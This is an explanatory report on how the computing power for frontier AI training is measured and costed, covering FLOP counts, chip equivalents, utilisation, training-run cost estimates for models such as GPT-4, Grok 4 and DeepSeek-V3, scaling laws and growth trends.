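# The computing power that frontier AI research needs, and how a large government programme would compare

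## Computing power and how it is counted

Frontier AI research is the work of building and studying the most capable current AI models, which are large neural networks that produce text, computer code and images. It requires computing power, or compute. A neural network starts as billions of random numbers, called parameters. Its developer makes it useful by training it, which means passing very large amounts of text through it on specialised chips and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch. A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), train the leading models on machines that cost billions of dollars. Several governments pay for computing capacity that researchers outside those companies can use. How large a public programme looks beside the companies depends a good deal on what one counts, and the common units are easy to misread.

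"Compute" can mean a rate or a total, much as a journey has a speed and a distance. The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these it does per second, written FLOP/s, and the size of a job is the number it takes in all. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the estimate of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI compute. People in the field write this as 2.1e25. For a sense of scale, a job of 1e27 FLOP, about fifty times as large, would keep an ordinary laptop busy for some 30 million years, by a comparison in the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

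Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which some authors count as one FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its own methods, counts it as two, as chip makers do when they quote speeds. Counting it as one gives a figure half as large for the same work.

A developer's compute goes to several kinds of work, and people often quote a figure for one as if it covered the others. The final training run produces the released model. R&D compute is all the compute the developer uses to make models, including final runs, experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls this the deployment phase and everything before it the development phase. A published "training compute"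 figure nearly always covers only the final run, so it can leave out much of the developer's compute. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more.

### Number formats

A computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and more bits let it store the number more precisely. Scientific simulation mostly uses 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Neural networks need much less precision. Developers typically trained them in 32 bits until about 2019 and then moved to 16. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum essay, says 8 bits is probably now the standard for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general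 text. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16.

Chips can process shorter numbers faster because they need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory. As a rule of thumb, halving the length doubles the peak speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, peaks at 9.89e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers and 1.979e15 in 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added a 4-bit format that is about twice as fast again, which developers use mostly for inference. When Epoch AI adds up the computation in a training run, it counts an 8-bit operation and a more precise 16-bit operation as one FLOP each.

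The size of an "exaflop" supercomputer, one that does 1e18 FLOP/s, depends on the number format used to measure its speed. About 500 H100s reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and about 1,000 do in 16-bit. The TOP500 list, the traditional ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses 64-bit arithmetic, in which an exaflop takes far more chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives average peak speeds of 1.05e13 FLOP/s in 64-bit and 3.66e14 in 16-bit for the chips that AI papers of 2021 used. An exaflop took roughly 95,000 of those chips in 64-bit and 2,700 in 16-bit. Comparing a national laboratory's exaflops with an AI company's without checking the format can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of 35.

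### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the capacity of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s (1.979e15 FLOP/s). Amazon's Trainium2 is 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, is 2.53. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knew of in early November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

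This measure is rough because it counts only peak arithmetic speed, whereas many jobs are limited by memory or by the links between chips. The limitation matters most for inference. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Analysts also do not entirely agree on the H100's peak speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use 1.513e15 FLOP/s as the 8-bit peak of the H800, a sister chip that they describe as having the same peak speed as the H100. That is about a quarter below the figure in Epoch's definition, and it is probably the speed of a slower plug-in version of the H100.

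Many companies do not disclose how many chips they use but do disclose electrical power, so fleet sizes are often given in gigawatts. Converting gigawatts to chips depends on how much power each chip needs in a working data centre. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and about 1,450 watts with networking and other equipment. One gigawatt can therefore power about 690,000 H100s. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

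A figure in gigawatts can also refer to either IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Those losses add about 8 per cent in the most efficient centres and much more in others. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025 but did not make clear which it meant. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI much more likely meant IT power and converts the figure to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI meant facility power, the total would be only a little over a million H100e.

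### Utilisation

Peak speed is how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait for data. In a real training run it constantly waits for data from its own memory or from other chips across the network, and memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves, not the share of time the chip is in use, so a chip can be busy around the clock at a utilisation of 30 per cent.

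Epoch AI assumes that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of their chips' peak performance. The measurements it collected from earlier work include 25 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent, because the H800s in their study have poorer memory and connections than H100s. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, they assume 5 to 20 per cent (1 to 10 in their appendix), because the model spends most of that stage generating text. Experiments also achieve less than final runs, because chips stand idle between jobs and some jobs fail.

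### Two ways to estimate a training run

When a developer publishes no figure, an outsider can start from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days in 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation does about 3.4e26 FLOP. Its peak speed is 100,000 × 9.89e14, or 9.89e19 FLOP/s. Forty per cent of that is about 4e19 FLOP/s, which the cluster sustains for 8.64 million seconds. Over the same 100 days, the same cluster would do only 1.3e26 FLOP at 15 per cent utilisation, or 6.8e26 in 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent.

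The other method starts from the model and never touches the hardware:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as this forward pass. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token, only the active ones count.

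Epoch estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8e25 FLOP. By the formula, that is about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The hypothetical 100,000-chip run above would use nine times as much computation.

The rule has exceptions. The original transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend, had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP for this model, but a layer-by-layer count gives 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from word embeddings, the tables that turn each token into numbers. They need almost no arithmetic but hold a large share of the parameters in a model that small.

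Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. For some closed models neither method works, so its staff estimate compute by comparing the models' test scores with those of models whose compute they know. When they tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### How large the known runs are

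The estimates below cover only final training runs. Epoch does not count a variant separately when it comes from further training of an existing model.

| Model | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1e25 | Second-hand reports of chips and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8e25 | Parameter count and dataset size |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6e26 | Company statements, hardware and training time |
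| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | about 5e26 | Grok 3's figures, scaled up from company statements |

GPT-4's estimated training compute is about twice the 1e25 FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 1e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Of the two lower figures in the table, Llama's is close to exact, while GPT-4's is one that Epoch labels speculative. The 90 per cent range for speculative estimates extends a factor of 31 either way, which, taken literally, is wide enough to include Grok 4.

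Epoch also revises its estimates. Its mid-2025 list had GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, inferred from test scores. *Power & grid demand*, a third-party site that reproduces Epoch's table as of June 2026, has it at 10^26.6, or about 4e26, which is six times as much, and puts Grok 3 lower, at about 3e26. Estimates like these are good enough to tell 1e25 from 1e26, but not to tell which of two models with similar estimates took more computing power.

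Grok 4, the largest training run listed by Epoch AI in September 2026, can be used to check the arithmetic. Epoch estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours, almost exactly 100,000 chips for 100 days, but puts the total at 5e26 FLOP, compared with 3.4e26 in the worked example. Together, Epoch's estimates imply that each chip averaged 5.6e14 FLOP/s. That would be 57 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which is very high, or 29 per cent of the 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. xAI's public statements are too vague to show which applies.

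Figures beyond Grok 4 are only guesses, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 publish no training figures. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of that year, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculates that training took about 1e27 FLOP, in a passage reproduced in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the reasoning behind such a number. It assumes 300 megawatts, a fraction of what a leading company had in late 2025, which powers some 200,000 H100s. Running those for three months in 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation gives 1.3e27 FLOP. This is a calculation of what Anthropic could have done, and it uses no data from the run itself.

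OpenAI has said a little more about GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* describes a post in which Nvidia's chief executive said they were Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation would do about 5e26 FLOP a month in 8-bit numbers, as much as Grok 4's entire run. Neither report gives the length of the run.

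## What one large training run costs

The cost of a training run depends on how the developer gets its chips and which expenses are counted. A developer that rents chips pays by the hour, one that owns them bears their depreciation, and one that neither rents nor owns chips must first buy a cluster. Researchers' pay and the experiments before the run are additional costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculated costs in three ways for leading models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023. It priced the final run first from hardware depreciation plus electricity, then from cloud rental rates, and for four models it added experiments and staff. The dollar figures are now old, but Epoch AI still uses the first method for the cost column in its database of AI models.

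### Renting the chips

Rent is the easiest of these to calculate, because a cloud provider charges a flat price per chip-hour that already includes electricity and networking. If an outsider knows the size of a run in FLOP, the formula that Denain and Wu use turns it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the run's FLOP by this number gives the chip-hours. Denain and Wu use a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

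Suppose a run takes 4e26 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4.5 in the June 2026 copy of Epoch's table. An H100 working in 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation does 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.42e18 FLOP an hour, so the run needs 281 million chip-hours. That costs $420 million at the lower price and $840 million at the higher one. Other assumptions about utilisation and number format move the answer a long way:

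| Format and utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 15% | 749 million | $1.12 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 16-bit, 40% | 281 million | $420 million | $840 million |
| 8-bit, 15% | 374 million | $560 million | $1.12 billion |
| 8-bit, 40% | 140 million | $210 million | $420 million |

The highest cost figure is more than ten times the lowest, for a run of the same size on the same chip. Utilisation accounts for a factor of 2.7, and price and number format each account for a factor of two.

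When outsiders know more about the cluster than about the FLOP, they can estimate chip-hours directly. Epoch AI priced GPT-4.5's final run this way, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours, or some $370 million at $2 an hour. To fit 4e26 FLOP into that many hours, each chip would have to average 61 per cent of its 16-bit peak or 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit figure is much easier to believe, as it was for Grok 4. If the run did use 8-bit arithmetic, the table's 16-bit rows overstate GPT-4.5's cost. Otherwise, either the run was smaller than 4e26 FLOP or the cluster was busier than Epoch assumed.

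### Owning the chips

An owner pays no hourly rate, but its chips lose value as better ones come onto the market. The amortised cost of a run is the part of that loss that falls within the run. To find it, Cottier and colleagues start from the price of a chip. They multiply by about 1.64 for the rest of the server, which includes ordinary processors, memory and the maker's markup, and by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers together. They then assume that the hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year, because the performance that a dollar buys had been improving at the matching rate. The cost of the run is approximately:

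amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss before compounding. The study calculates the cost of electricity separately, multiplying the chips' rated power by the share of it they typically draw (75 per cent for Nvidia's), an allowance for cooling, the number of hours and the industrial price of power.

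OpenAI never published what hardware it used to train GPT-4, but according to second-hand reports the model trained on Nvidia's A100 chips for about three months. The run ended in August 2022. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 including its share of the server and network. By the spring of 2022 it had lost 43 per cent of its value and was worth about $17,400, so an hour's use cost 64 cents. The study puts the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, enough for roughly 26,000 A100s. Over three months those chips supply 57 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $37 million. Electricity adds a few million dollars, bringing the total to about $40 million, which matches the study's own estimate.

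The cluster cost $800 million to buy, but using it for one run cost $40 million. The run took up three months of a working life of several years, and the cluster's early loss of value had already happened. After the run, the cluster could train other models or serve customers. But the buyer needed the full $800 million before the run could start. A new entrant, including a government that owns no cluster, would need the same sum unless it could rent one. Across the models in the study, the purchase price was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost.

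Clusters have since grown much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026 costs $38 billion in up-front capital expenditure and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so nearly all the money is spent before the first job runs.

Amortised figures are less certain than purchase prices because they need more guesses. Cottier and colleagues think their purchase prices for Nvidia hardware are accurate to within a factor of two, and their amortised costs to within a factor of three or four. For models trained on Google's own TPU chips, the amortised costs could be out by a factor of five. Google does not sell TPUs, so the study estimated their cost, at about $5,000 each, from manufacturing costs and the prices of comparable Nvidia chips. Doubling the assumed rate of depreciation raises the amortised estimates by only about 30 per cent, because hardware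 that loses value faster is also worth less by the time the run begins.

### Why the methods disagree

In the 2024 study, costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from the amortised method. Rental prices also cover the building, staff and the provider's profit, whereas the amortised method counts only servers, network and electricity. The rental prices in the study were public list prices for three-year contracts, and large customers can negotiate lower ones. The study therefore favours the amortised method for frontier developers, most of which own their hardware or have private deals.

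The two methods for estimating cost could be checked against real bills for only two models, both small by today's standards. BLOOM was an open model that an international group of researchers trained with a public grant, and OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

| Model | Amortised estimate | Rental estimate | Cost from the developers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | about $1.2 million |
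| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.98 million |

The study inferred the cost of BLOOM's final run by assigning it 37 per cent of a €3 million grant, which was the run's share of the project's energy use. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, by about a third for BLOOM and about two-thirds for OPT. Two models are a small sample, but they suggest that developers who depend on someone else's machines should expect to pay more than the amortised figure.

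Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways and got $490 million both times. It first multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It then added hardware depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Electricity accounts for roughly $40 million of the second total, which leaves about $1.80 per H100-hour for the hardware. By this reckoning, renting an H100 in 2025 cost about as much as owning one. But both totals depend on the same uncertain estimate of chip-hours.

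### What the money pays for

Cottier and colleagues also divided the costs into components. The table's middle column gives an average across the frontier models in their study, and the right-hand column gives the range for the four models whose full development costs they estimated: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

| Component | Share of a final run | Share of full development |
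|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | not given separately |
| Rest of the servers | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Electricity | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including equity | not counted | 29–49% |

The hardware shares are approximate. The study assumed that the network took 19 per cent of every cluster's purchase price, and it based the servers' share on three comparisons between the price of a complete Nvidia server and the price of its chips. It also left out the cost of the building. Chips and servers make up 73 per cent of the cost of a final run in the table, but Epoch AI puts servers at 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre in May 2026, including the building and its upkeep. Memory is the main expense within the chip, at 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components in 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

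Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run, although a large power supply can be hard to get. If the price of electricity doubled, an average run in the study would cost only about 9 per cent more.

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by counting the people whom each developer credited on its paper. They assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20 per cent of their time on the model, with a range from 5 to 80 per cent, and cost the company about $330,000 a year including equity. Both numbers are uncertain, and equity is the hardest part to value. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19 and 33 per cent. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, 49 per cent, partly because Google credited 941 contributors and its own chips cost it little. Cottier and colleagues warn that this is probably unusual.

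The study estimated the hardware cost of developing each model by multiplying the cost of its final training run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover experiments, failed runs and later adjustment of the model. This raises GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Since hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, developing GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million. The true figure may well be higher, because later disclosures suggest that the leading companies spend much more on experiments than a factor of 2.2 allows. Staff costs made up almost the same share of the total for GPT-4 as for GPT-3 three and a half years earlier, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. With so few models to compare, the study advises against assuming that the share has stayed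 the same since.

### The billion-dollar run

Between 2016 and the end of 2023, the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. The estimate comes from 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reported the same rate from an earlier set of 45 models. Using rental prices makes the individual costs twice as high, but growth is almost the same, at a factor of 2.5 a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the most doubtful, changes the estimate more, raising it to a factor of about 3 a year.

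Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Some in the industry expected this sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost an estimated less than half of that under Epoch's mid-range assumptions.

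If costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, the most expensive training run of July 2025 would have cost about $310 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which implies growth by a factor of about 2.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

After that, the record cost in public data stops rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database over time. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost and about where Grok 4 had put it a year earlier. The trend would have reached about $740 million by then.

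However, the database is a poor guide to the most recent runs, because it can include only models about which something is known. Epoch AI has a cost figure for 225 of the 3,731 models it lists. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate for a more expensive run. If OpenAI trained it on 100,000 GB200s, the cluster had the capacity of 253,000 H100s. At $1.50 to $2.00 per H100-equivalent hour, that would cost $280 million to $370 million a month, or $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion for a three-month run. The forecast may therefore already have come true, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing how long the run lasted.

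Epoch AI has raised its own estimate of the growth rate, and its November 2026 dashboard shows training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch does not explain how it measured this, but the figure is consistent with two others on the dashboard. Training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4. If costs had risen that fast since GPT-4, the first billion-dollar run would have come in late 2025, but no published estimate shows one.

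### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million, which is the best-known training cost of recent years and one of the smallest. DeepSeek used the rental method, multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed price of $2 an hour, although it had not rented the chips at that price.

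The 2.788 million H800 chip-hours reported for training DeepSeek-V3 are credible. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters on any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, the training run took 3.3e24 FLOP. That works out to 3.3e14 FLOP/s per chip, or about 22 per cent of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800, an ordinary utilisation for such a chip.

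DeepSeek's run was cheap mainly because it was small. Training GPT-4 took about six times as many operations and cost about seven times as much, at $40 million, so the two developers paid similar amounts per operation. DeepSeek's achievement was to build a strong model with so few operations.

When DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure, it said that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and hardware purchases. In January 2025, when DeepSeek became famous outside the industry, many commentators treated the $5.6 million as the cost of creating the model, or even of running the company, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. A fair comparison is with another final run, such as Grok 4's, which cost $490 million. The $4.1 billion that Anthropic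 spent on training its models in 2025, by Epoch AI's account of press reports, covers a whole year's R&D compute, and DeepSeek's equivalent is unknown.

Spending by other Chinese developers gives some idea of its size. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, 23 per cent of it on final runs, and that Z.ai spent $216 million, 12 per cent of it on final runs. If DeepSeek's final run was a similar share of the computing that went into V3, the model took between $25 million and $45 million of compute in total, with salaries on top. Buying the cluster would have cost even more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would come to about $60 million even at $30,000 for each chip with its server and network, a low price for such hardware.

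## Why training runs grow and how fast

Over the past decade, frontier companies have mostly made their training runs bigger, although DeepSeek did well with a small one. Bigger runs have produced better models, and developers can roughly predict the improvement before they spend the money.

### Scaling laws

A language model in training guesses the next token of its text over and over, giving a probability to each candidate. The less probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, the larger its error, which researchers call the loss. When researchers train a series of ever larger models and plot the loss against compute, the points fall on a smooth curve called a scaling law:

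loss ≈ L₀ + k × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and researchers fit the other three numbers to their results. L₀ is the error that remains however much compute is used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the error falls in proportion to C^(−α). A 2022 study by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, implies an α of about 0.15. At that value, ten times as much compute multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, and halving that error takes about a hundred times as much compute.

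The table below shows the removable error relative to that of a run of 1e24 FLOP, which is set at 100. The cost of each run is based on a price of $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute | Cost | Removable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | $1.4 million | 100 |
| 1e25 FLOP | $14 million | 71 |
| 1e26 FLOP | $140 million | 50 |
| 1e27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 35 |

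Going from the first row to the second costs about $13 million and removes 29 points of error. Going from the third to the fourth costs about $1.3 billion and removes 15, so each point costs about 200 times as much. The table is also an extrapolation, because DeepMind fitted its curve to models smaller than any of today's frontier models.

Developers pay these prices because a modest fall in loss has tended to bring a large gain in skill. GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote rudimentary text, while GPT-4, released four years later, could solve hard problems. A company also pays for the final run only once and can then sell the model to any number of customers. The curve also lowers the risk, because a developer can train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate how good a large one will be. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's loss this way.

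A training run takes about six operations per parameter per token, so extra compute can go towards more parameters or more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of it into larger models. GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 study found that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Developers have since used even more tokens per parameter, partly because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that about 120 tokens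 per active parameter may suit the mixture-of-experts models of 2026. At that ratio, a run of 1e27 FLOP would train a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters on about 144 trillion tokens.

### The growth rate and its parts

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for training compute, which differ mainly in the models they cover. It estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year for AI models of all kinds since 2010, and by a factor of 5 a year (90 per cent range 4 to 6) for frontier language models since 2020. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 1,650 and the second by about 3,100. Both rates are unusually fast, since mobile phone adoption, according to Epoch AI, only doubled each year at its fastest.

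To find where the growth comes from, Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each point since 2018 and fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of each training run.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
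| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The product of the three factors is 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41, or about 3.65 a year, while training compute measured directly grew by a factor of 4.17 a year. The figures differ because developers disclose the chip count for some models and the run length for others, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. When Epoch used only the models for which it had all three numbers, the product was 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. Better utilisation may have added a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models. The number of chips accounts for more of the growth among the five largest models, at 48 per cent.

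Faster chips usually cost more, so the table does not show how much of the growth comes from higher spending. In Filan's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 podcast interview, Epoch's director gave a rough estimate that compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year and hardware was improving by a factor of 1.35. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add instead of multiplying, better hardware explains about a fifth of the growth. Longer runs and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers explain some of the rest, but Sevilla thought the most important factor was developers' willingness to spend more.

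He was less sure why spending has risen so smoothly. One possibility, which he took from an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is that developers want to learn from runs at each size before risking a much larger one. Another is that developers gain by waiting, because the same money will buy a better model next year.

Estimates of this growth rate depend on which models are counted and how they are dated. Epoch AI dates each model by its release, because outsiders rarely know when training began. Sevilla expected the models that companies were testing internally to be two to four times larger than the public ones. Epoch's study of frontier models left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems that play the board game Go. They used so much compute on simulated games that including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.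 Growth did slow once runs passed about 1e22 FLOP, perhaps because developers then needed large dedicated clusters, but Epoch is not confident of that explanation.

At these rates, a fixed amount of compute soon stops being exceptional. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 1e25 FLOP and two above 1e26 in April 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. By contrast, the number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a public computer that could match it in the year it opened could do only a twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later.

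### Algorithmic progress

Developers can reach the same performance with less compute by using better methods, such as more efficient network designs, cleaner training text and better ways of adjusting the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, with a range of 2 to 6. At a factor of 3, a result that takes 1e26 FLOP today would take about 3.3e25 next year and 1.1e25 the year after.

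Sevilla's example was GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, guessed that training it in 2019 had cost about $100,000. In 2024 he trained an equivalent model for about $700. Cheaper hardware, at a factor of 1.35 a year, accounts for a factor of about 4.5 of that 140-fold saving over five years. The remaining factor of 32 is about 2 a year, the bottom of Epoch's range. The calculation is rough because the 2019 cost was a guess.

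DeepSeek-V3 fits the same pattern. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the compute to train. If the compute needed for a given quality of model falls by a factor of 3 a year, matching GPT-4 would by then have taken almost seven times less. DeepSeek reported results that rivalled those of models newer than GPT-4, so V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but by far less than the headlines about its cost suggested.

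Developers who follow the frontier can save a lot of money. Algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 4 a year. At that rate, training a model as good as Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, should cost about $30 million two years later. This assumes that the follower knows the better methods. Companies keep some of these secret, and finding new ones takes a lot of compute for experiments.

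Frontier spending keeps rising even as methods improve, because the leading developers use better methods to build better models rather than to save money. A method that makes each operation three times as productive also makes a large run more worthwhile. If compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, the leading runs improve as though compute alone were growing 15-fold a year. A company that took the savings instead would end up selling last year's quality while its competitors sold something better.

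### Why GPT-5 was smaller

The compute used to train OpenAI's GPT models grew about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation until GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5's final training run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September of that year they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling the compute for post-training then improved a model at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining, and cost far less because post-training was so small. In Epoch's round-number example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now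 get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining rests on limited data and varies from test to test.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute. The methods needed a lot of testing, which is slower on a large model. They also needed high-quality practice tasks, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming than OpenAI's, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, although Epoch is unsure how much that mattered.

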